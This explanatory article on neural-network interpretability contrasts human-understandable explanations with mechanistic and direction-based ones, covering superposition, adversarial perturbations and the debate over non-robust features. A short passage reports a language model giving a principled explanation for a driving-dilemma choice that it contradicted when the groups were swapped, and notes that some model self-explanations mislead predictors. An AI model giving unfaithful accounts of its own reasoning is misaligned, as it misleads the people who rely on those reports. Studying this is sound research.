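# Human-understandable explanations versus mechanistic or direction-based explanations of neural networks

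## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by making small corrections over many examples. Nobody writes down the rule a trained network uses to distinguish a dog from a fox, so anyone who wants to know it has to look for it after training. Interpretability is the field devoted to finding such rules.

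An explanation in human terms accounts for a network's behaviour in words or concepts people already have, such as "the picture shows floppy ears". Other explanations use units that need not mean anything to people, such as a pattern of tiny pixel changes, a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, or a summary of the network's values written for another program to process. People can find an explanation clear even when it is false of the network, and they may have no use for a true one. Researchers have not settled whether a single explanation can be both clear and true, or who or what must be able to use it.

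### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in layers. The simplest layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each number in the result. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes this as σ(Wx + b). A common σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of W and b are the weights. In an image classifier, the first x holds the pixel values, and the last layer produces one score per label. The label with the highest score is the answer. Each layer in between produces a list of numbers for the picture. That list is the activation at that layer, and each position in it is a neuron, or unit.

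Anyone with a neural network's file can read everything in it. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson calls networks completely transparent in that sense, but adds that people still feel there is more to know. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the situation to that of a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Researchers still lack a list of the variables that matter. They call these variables features, meaning functions of the input that a network may use, such as how strongly a picture shows a floppy ear.

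In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned the hopeful guess that each neuron represents one feature. Researchers usually labelled a neuron by collecting the images that gave it its highest values and looking for what they shared. These are the images x that maximise ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the activation and eᵢ picks out neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v. Such a vector is a direction that assigns a weight to every neuron, and ⟨φ(x), v⟩ measures how far the activation extends along it. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images along random directions shared strokes and loops, just as the top images for single neurons did. The results looked similar in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. They suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

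Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured what each neuron detects instead of judging by eye whether rows of pictures looked alike. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels with about 1,200 visual concepts, and marked the regions where each neuron's value was in its top half per cent. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its marked regions and the concept's labelled regions overlapped by more than 4 per cent of their combined area. They then applied a random rotation to the 256-neuron activation of one AlexNet layer, which mixes the neurons' values. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's answers stay exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the study, also found a large drop in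 a second AlexNet trained on different images.

The first claim of 2013 is only partly true. The information does not depend on the choice of axes, but the learned axes match human words far better than random ones do, at least for the concepts in that labelled collection. Two networks can behave identically even though one is much easier to describe in words.

Single neurons are an imperfect unit for explaining a network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in a vision network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It calls such neurons polysemantic and defines a feature as a direction in the space of neuron activations, with single neurons as a special case.

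### Superposition

The muddle may arise partly because networks have too few dimensions to give each feature its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small ReLU networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which it called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles. Levine illustrates this with five directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are each present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions, and projecting it onto the first direction gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the second feature. Interference does little harm when few features are present at once, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

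*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) recovers both features, except when both are on and cancel out. If each is on independently with a small probability p, that happens in only p² of cases. But the best linear reading explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. So when a simple reading fails to find a feature, that is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

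Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions do not overlap. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the toy-model results carry over to large networks. Treating a feature as a direction is a working model that often fits, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

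### Adversarial perturbations

The second finding of Szegedy and colleagues is the better known. For a classifier f, an image x and some wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces the wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, and the last condition keeps every pixel in its allowed range. The solution r is called an adversarial perturbation, and x + r an adversarial example. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate search, which found a barely visible change for every network and image they tried. AlexNet classified all the adversarial examples in one randomly chosen set as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

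*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial perturbations as small but deliberately worst-case. Choosing the worst case matters. In one digit network from the 2013 experiments, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, while adversarial perturbations of average size 0.065 made the network misclassify every one.

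The perturbations also caused errors in a network they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations for one digit-recognition network, enlarged them to size 0.1, and tested the perturbed images on another network trained on entirely different images. The second network misclassified 43 per cent of them, compared with 2.7 per cent of images with noise of the same size.

### Four explanations of one answer

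Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and someone asks why.

Most people who ask why a neural network labeled a photo "Labrador retriever" would want an answer like "It has floppy ears." In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) traced how floppy-ear detectors in the network GoogLeNet contributed to that label. They also warned that describing the detectors in words loses detail, since GoogLeNet has several of them, and each responds to ears with slightly different droopiness, length and surroundings.

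A researcher could instead produce a perturbation r that turns "dog" into "ostrich". This is an exact fact about the network: the answer depended on whatever r altered. A person comparing the two pictures sees nothing to name. (Whether such patterns are real regularities in the data, so-called non-robust features, is a question about adversarial perturbations in general.)

A direction-based explanation would be that the activation at some layer had an unusually large component along a vector v, and that the later weights turn this into a higher "dog" score. The vector might correspond to ears, or it might not correspond to anything there is a word for.

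Last, there could be a proof that f(x + r) = "dog" for every r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε is some fixed distance. Szegedy and colleagues sketched a way to get one by bounding how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and multiplying the bounds. A small product rules out adversarial examples. The bounds they computed for AlexNet's eight layers multiply to almost 800,000, which is so large that it guarantees almost nothing, but the logic is sound. Such a proof would exclude any reason for "dog" that a change no larger than ε could remove, but it wouldn't give the actual reason.

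All four could be true of the same photograph, but if the proof holds, the perturbation that yields "ostrich" must be larger than ε.

### Meaningful, faithful, complete, useful for prediction

An explanation is meaningful to people if it uses concepts they have and they can follow it. Feeling that they have followed it is poor evidence of anything else about the explanation, including whether it is correct. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

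An explanation of a neural network is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a text generator that explains a classifier's decisions after being trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations will sound right regardless of what the classifier did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

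Image classifiers that justify each answer by parts of the picture often credit a part with evidence from elsewhere in the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, replaced a part's pixels with the mean colour and found that existing models still credited the part with 75 to 95 per cent of its earlier evidence. That evidence had to come from the rest of the image, because these networks mix information across the whole picture before they score any part. When the researchers restricted the models to encoding each part from its own pixels, accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. A classifier they built to keep the parts separate retained 3 per cent of a masked part's evidence.

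Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's at each layer. The second standard is much stricter, since very different procedures can produce the same outputs. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions and the results vary between tasks and models.

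A complete explanation leaves out nothing that matters to the behaviour. An explanation that a network labels an image "dog" because of the animal's floppy ears could be correct but incomplete, since the ears might account for only a tenth of the "dog" score. The full list of weights is complete and faithful, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. Any shorter explanation leaves something out. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, but many smaller weights had no known role, and the neurons might still respond to something else on rare occasions.

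Usefulness for prediction is the easiest of the four to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a predictor model another model's answer to one question and asked it to guess the answer to a similar question, with and without the first model's own explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

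The figure ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 language models, but 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women switched places.

Mayne and colleagues treat how much an explanation helps predict a model's behavior as the test of its faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions the view that this help is a special case of faithfulness, whereas *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) counts it as usefulness, which it distinguishes from faithfulness. That distinction seems right. If the classifier used only the texture of fur, "floppy ears" would still predict "dog" rather well on ordinary photographs,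 because the ears and the fur tend to appear together.

### How much support a claim has

Whatever an explanation asserts, there is the further matter of how much stands behind it. Four strengths of support are worth telling apart.

| Support | Example for the dog classifier | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The images that most excite a neuron all show floppy ears | Whether the network uses the neuron that way |
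| Experimental evidence for one claim | Removing a direction lowers the "dog" score on the tested photographs | Other inputs, and other routes to the same answer |
| Average-case estimate | Removing it changes the answer in some stated share of photographs from a stated source | Which photographs, and how bad the worst one is |
| Certificate | A proof that no change within distance ε alters the label | Everything outside the stated set |

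The scale grades claims, and two claims about the same experiment can fall at different points on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, this establishes that refusal can be read from that layer, but it is still a hypothesis that the layer produces the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, there is evidence that they affect refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is the only mechanism or that it holds up against new kinds of attack. Shi and colleagues divide this range more finely into six levels, from the claim that an activation carries some statistical information about a feature to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

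An average-case estimate needs a stated distribution of inputs. Researchers usually get the estimate by sampling, but they can also deduce it from the weights, which makes it a mechanistic estimate. Even a correct average-case estimate does not rule out errors on specific inputs. The digit network's estimated error rate under random noise was correctly zero, but for every image there was a smaller perturbation that caused an error.

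Only a certificate gives a worst-case guarantee, and that guarantee applies only to a specified set of inputs. For example, the set of pictures within a small distance ε of one dog photograph usually contains no other dog photograph.

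## Adversarial perturbations as evidence of what a network uses

A perturbation that changes a network's label for an image from "dog" to "ostrich" shows that the network is sensitive to some pattern of tiny pixel changes, but not that it relies on that pattern to classify ordinary photographs. In the years after Szegedy and colleagues published such examples, researchers tended to treat them as aberrations caused by chance quirks of the training data or the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of the patterns are real regularities in the images, which predict the label well but which people don't see. They concluded that as long as networks rely on such patterns, nobody should expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

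### Useful and robustly useful features

Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Ilyas and colleagues call f ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over labelled examples. Such a feature tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

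E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, usually all those of length at most ε, and "inf" selects the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even at γ = 0, which means an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, u and v. The first equals 0.1y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, where y is the label, and the second equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, u has a usefulness of 0.995 and v of 0.707. The better predictor is u, which is almost never wrong, whereas v is wrong about one time in six. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.2 can reduce the usefulness of v to 0.566 and that of u to −0.995.

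Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour v over u. Adversarial training instead minimises E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)], where L is the loss, a measure of error. Relying on a feature like u increases this worst-case loss.

### Learning from altered pictures

Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs and examined what new networks learned from them. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes.

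For the "robustified" dataset they began with an adversarially trained network. Let g(x) be its activation in the layer just before the scores. For each training image x they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels in a thousand small steps to minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where x_r is the image under adjustment. The finished x_r produces nearly the same activation as x, and they gave it x's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should come from the randomly chosen starting image, so it should predict nothing. (This assumes that the adjustment leaves those other features alone.)

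A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way correctly classified 85.4 per cent of unmodified test images, and 48.2 per cent when an attacker could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3 and 4.5 per cent, and adversarial training gave 90.8 and 82.5 per cent. The new network therefore gained much of the robust network's robustness from the images alone. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset using an ordinary network instead of the robust one, a new network trained on it correctly classified 87.7 per cent of unmodified images but only 0.8 per cent of attacked ones.

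The other two datasets look mislabelled. For each image, the researchers chose a target label, added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network give that label, and then labelled the image with the target. They chose targets at random in one dataset and always used the next class in the list in the other, so every dog was labelled "frog". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals, but allowed perturbations of length up to 3.

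| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label, which becomes the label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next label, which becomes the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The right-hand column is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the nine groups are dogs. If every category has the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent, although the shifted labels would not train it to do so.

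In the dataset in the bottom row, floppy ears predict "frog". A network that learned this would mislabel test dogs as frogs, so the 43.7 per cent of correct answers must come from something else in the pictures. The perturbation was the only other thing the researchers had tied to the labels. The new network gave the shifted answer, the one that the visible content of its training images supported, only 16.2 per cent of the time. When the perturbations were made against a robust network, the network trained on the resulting images gave 5.8 per cent correct answers and 65.5 per cent shifted ones.

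### The argument about explanations

From these experiments Ilyas and colleagues moved to explanations in a few sentences. Spelled out, their argument runs as follows.

1. Ordinary collections of pictures contain useful, non-robust features.
2. Networks with ordinary training use them.
3. The features mean nothing to people.
4. A faithful explanation has to mention what the network uses.
5. Therefore a faithful explanation of such a network contains parts that mean nothing to people. A method that makes explanations look natural by filtering those parts out hides something the network uses.
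6. To get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful, one has to change the training, so that the network stops using such features.

Each of the first four claims can fail separately, and critics have gone after most of them.

### Do the pictures contain such features?

The perturbations may have carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features, and the new networks may have learned from those. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this with ten features from a robust linear classifier, which are simple enough that their robustness can be calculated exactly. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the randomly relabelled images scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary test images. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 per cent (Goh compares with 88 per cent, which is the Restricted ImageNet figure), so robust features explain at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing,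 or about a quarter. More complicated robust features might explain more. On the next-label dataset, the same test gave 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply to its critics, explains why the two datasets differ. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to shift it by 0.1. Random labels have no correlation with the feature, but each perturbation pushes it slightly towards the assigned label, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.1 and a network can learn from it. If instead every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the perturbations raise it only to −0.9, so a network that relied on the feature would mistake ordinary cats for dogs and dogs for cats. The randomly relabelled images are therefore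 weak evidence for non-robust features, and the next-label images are much better evidence.

A different worry is that a network can learn a great deal from wrong labels even without perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it reached 63.1 per cent accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unmodified images, labelled with the wrong answers, scored 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test set. In a second experiment, Wallace labelled pictures of clothing with the answers of a digit classifier, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on these pictures then recognised 91 per cent of handwritten digits. Wallace explains the results as distillation, in which the new network partly copies the old one because the labels carry information about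 it.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will call a horse on grass a frog, and a new network can learn the same association from that mistake. They replied that the new network has still learned a feature that works on ordinary pictures, which was their original claim. The reply is fair but limited, because it means conceding that learning from wrong labels doesn't show whether people can see the feature. People can see a green background, after all. The claim that the features are invisible to people depends instead on how small the perturbations were.

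The formal definition has also drawn criticism. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh combined a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The definition counts this mixture as a useful, non-robust feature, although neither part is both useful and fragile. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran called the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, there is another function that matches it on all the data but differs from it at nearby points, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with Goh that the field needs a better definition, but replied that their experiment rules out his mixtures. In the next-label dataset, only the useless part of a mixture would change. The useful part would still match the original class, so a network that learned to link it to the new label would fail the ordinary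 test.

### Perturbations that carry nothing useful

Nakkiran also built perturbations that fool a network without containing any feature from which another network can learn. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps that make the network f more confident in a target label t, and pulls the image back whenever it strays further than ε from the original. Nakkiran added a second aim. At each step the perturbation also had to keep ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting values, confident in the true label y:

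minimise L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

If moving a dog picture towards "plane" makes it bluer, and blue really does suggest a plane, the other ten networks will also respond to the blue, so the second term will cancel it and leave only the changes peculiar to f.

With perturbations of length up to 2.5, both methods fooled f more than 99 per cent of the time. On a newly trained network, the usual perturbations produced the target label in 82.5 per cent of cases and the new ones in 1.7 per cent. Nakkiran then repeated the next-label experiment. A network trained on images with the usual perturbations scored 33.2 per cent on the ordinary test. A network trained on images with the new perturbations scored 2.8 per cent and gave the shifted label 70.8 per cent of the time, because it had learned from the visible content of the pictures, as a person would.

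Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran's second construction uses squares that are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and the wrong label on one in ten. A simple linear rule separates black from white and withstands pixel changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet18, a common image network, was robust after one pass through 10,000 of these squares. After it had memorised them, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image.

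Engstrom and colleagues replied that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's other flaws would not eliminate all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't come from useful features "adversarial bugs", meaning perturbations that work without adding or removing any feature of the data.

This limits what an adversarial perturbation can explain. When a perturbation changes a network's label from "dog" to "ostrich", looking at it won't reveal whether it removed a regularity of dog pictures or exploited a quirk of one set of weights. Trying the perturbation on independently trained networks helps distinguish the two, as does training a new network on many perturbations of the same kind.

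### Useful for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accepted the original results and asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides training with labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the activation-matching procedure and trained networks on them in four ways. One method used labels. In the other three, the network learned without labels to match two altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the class from the network's activations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original pictures.

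By this measure, the robust images kept at least 79 per cent of the original accuracy under every method, but the non-robust images kept only 31 per cent under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

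This has some force as an objection to the word "real". People recognise a dog by features that are useful for many purposes, and it is reasonable to expect the same of features that capture what a dog looks like. Engstrom and colleagues had also said in 2019 that a feature can be present in the data without every network learning it. But the finding does little to support explanations in human terms. An explanation of why a classifier trained with labels classified an image as a dog has to include the shortcuts it used, whether or not a network trained in another way would have found them. An explanation that left out a backdoor would likewise be badly wrong, even though a backdoor isn't a real feature of dogs either.

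### Do ordinary networks rely on them?

The mislabelled datasets show that a network can learn from non-robust features when the visible content of its training pictures is misleading. They don't show how much a network uses those features when it is trained on normal photographs, where it can also learn from visible features such as ears and fur.

Nakkiran derived a prediction from the table above. The ten labels are interchangeable, so every label in the next-label dataset can be shifted back by one place. The dataset then consists of correctly labelled pictures with barely visible perturbations. A network trained on it would misclassify ordinary test images by one place about 43.7 per cent of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Non-robust features can therefore outweigh visible ones that are just as predictive, although in this case the non-robust features were deliberately strengthened.

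Unaltered images also provide some evidence. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features that favor the wrong class in those images. If that is right, these features influence answers in everyday use. But none of this evidence shows what fraction of a particular "dog" score comes from them, and that fraction could range from almost none to most of the score, depending on the photograph.

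### Do they mean nothing to people?

A brittle feature can still be comprehensible to humans, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". A feature is brittle if a small change can reverse it. A person may be unable to see a small change, but people can describe many things that they can't see. For instance, Ilyas and colleagues mention theoretical examples in which every input carries a faint signal that encodes its label. Nobody would notice such a signal in a photograph, but "a faint mark in the corner reveals the label" is a good explanation in human terms.

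*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts experiments in which people chose, from several options, the label they thought a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly well above chance. But choosing between labels is much easier than saying what in the picture suggests one, which an explanation has to do.

The non-robust features that researchers have isolated look like noise. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares maps of the pixels that influence a robust and a non-robust classifier of organ scans, and finds that the robust network's map makes more anatomical sense. Hendrycks and Gilmer, who wrote one of the comments that Engstrom and colleagues answered, had shown that networks can learn from the finest detail of pictures alone. A person can understand the explanation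 "it used very fine detail", but it would not help them guess the network's answer to the next photograph. So the claim that these features mean nothing to people fairly describes most known examples, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a non-robust feature, and a better method of description could make it false in particular cases.

### What a faithful explanation has to mention

Only a complete explanation has to describe everything the network uses. An explanation that attributes 60 per cent of a "dog" score to the ears and 40 per cent to patterns without a name is incomplete, but it is faithful and people can understand all of it. The argument rules out a complete explanation of an ordinary network in familiar words. It also rules out the common practice of reporting the ears without mentioning the rest.

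As for changing the training, Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does in a case simple enough to solve. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same spread Σ. The best ordinary classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training learns the same means but replaces the true spread by

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

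where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the attacker gets stronger. The formula holds for attackers below a certain strength. In the earlier example u has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0001, which gives it a weight of 1,000, and v has a weight of 1. If λ is 100, for illustration, the weight of u falls to about 9 and that of v hardly moves. The classifier still uses the fragile coordinate, but much less, and its weights come closer to the direct line between the two classes.

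Changing how a network is trained can therefore remove much of the obstacle, with some loss of accuracy, but no theorem guarantees that people will be able to name the features that remain. Robustness to small pixel changes is an imperfect proxy for meaning to people. Changing only the training images is also less effective than it first appeared. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, to test networks trained on robustified images. Training with labels gave about 19 per cent accuracy against perturbations of length up to 0.5, close to the original figure of 22 per cent. When they trained without labels and limited the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's overall length, accuracy fell as low as 0.23 per cent.

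### Superposition as a cause

A second account, suggested by *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that overlapping feature directions could make a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, since an attacker can move one feature by nudging all the others that overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025) later tested this idea at length in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

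Some arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Let 100 features share a layer with 20 dimensions, and let wᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1. Spread the directions evenly, so that no dimension gets more than its share, and ignore the bias and the ReLU. If an attacker changes the strengths of the features by δ₁, …, δ₁₀₀, the readout of feature i, its projection onto wᵢ, changes by

Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) δⱼ

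The largest change that a perturbation of length ε can cause is ε times the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers wᵢ·wⱼ. With even spreading, the squares add up to 100/20 = 5, so the largest change is √5·ε, or about 2.24ε. Without overlap, every term except wᵢ·wᵢ = 1 is zero, so the largest change is ε.

Feature i supplies 1 of the 5 and the other 99 features supply 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. The attacker raises feature i by 0.45ε and changes each of the others by roughly 0.09ε, and together those 99 smaller changes produce four-fifths of the movement in the readout. A person would see a faint mixture of 99 things unrelated to feature i.

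The amplification is modest, though, because it equals only the square root of the number of features per dimension. A tenfold effect in one layer requires 100 features per dimension. Random noise of length ε moves the readout by about 0.22ε with overlap and 0.1ε without, so the worst case is ten times worse than noise either way. This gap exists in any space with many dimensions, and overlap increases its absolute size. Gorton and Lewis expect errors to build up from layer to layer, which would increase the total effect, but a negative bias in each layer counteracts this by cutting off small interference.

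Their toy networks have the same dimensions as the example. Each compresses 100 features into 20 numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilds them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The network stores more features when they are rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where features form pairs that point in opposite directions. They then trained networks adversarially and found that these stored fewer features per dimension at the same rarity. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

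Researchers don't know the true features of a real network, so they can't count them. Gorton and Lewis instead measured crowding in ResNet18 indirectly, using the error of a sparse autoencoder. This model tries to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, which should be harder when features are more crowded. Given the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, and the improvement grew with the strength of the adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than less crowding. However, the activations of robust networks may also vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild too.

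Adversarial images also activated more directions in the dictionary. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average number of active directions rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a many-step attack, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. A September 2025 correction fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences in the paper's first version. Any unusual image might activate more directions, so this is weaker evidence than the toy experiments. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and test whether its robustness changed as a result.

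Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to that by narrowing one layer. In their synthetic task, a network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and must identify the class with the most evidence. They proved that the best perturbation for changing the answer from class j to class k is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), where Wₑ is the compression matrix and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by the usual attack matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

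Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the last layer of image classifiers. With 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted how an attack would disturb the eight classes it didn't involve, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. These correlations were calculated over successful attacks, so attacks evidently still worked with 10 dimensions, even though overlap in the last layer explained little about them. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

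### Why perturbations transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to different networks learning the same non-robust features from the data. They trained five network architectures on next-label images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since other networks learn nothing useful from them and are rarely fooled by them.

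Whether perturbations transfer between networks depends more on how the networks were trained than on their architecture. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transfer well between networks with different architectures when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture trained by different methods.

Stevinson and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to represent features that often occur together in directions that interfere little with each other, so correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features. In their synthetic task, when the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting values arranged the features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When each class tended to occur with one other, 33 per cent transferred. When correlations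 linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly identical arrangements and 98 per cent transferred. Because the correlations are properties of the data, this explanation is at least partly compatible with the 2019 one.

### What adversarial training removes

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two accounts. He used the same toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped when the length of its direction fell below 0.01. Across the range of feature rarity he studied, adversarially trained networks always dropped more features than ordinary networks did, which would explain why they have less superposition.

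To find out which features disappear, Elimadi built data with 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 "non-robust" features, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and no others at every level of rarity. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels of rarity.

The result is remarkably clean, largely because of the chosen amplitudes. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, which comes to about 1 because the large, robust features dominate that length. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, and all the active ones in a typical input have a combined length of between 0.5 and 0.7, so the attacker can wipe out or reverse all of them at once. Failing to reconstruct a non-robust feature also adds at most 0.04 to the network's squared-error loss, compared with up to 36 for a robust one. With these numbers,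 it would have been surprising if adversarial training had kept the non-robust features.

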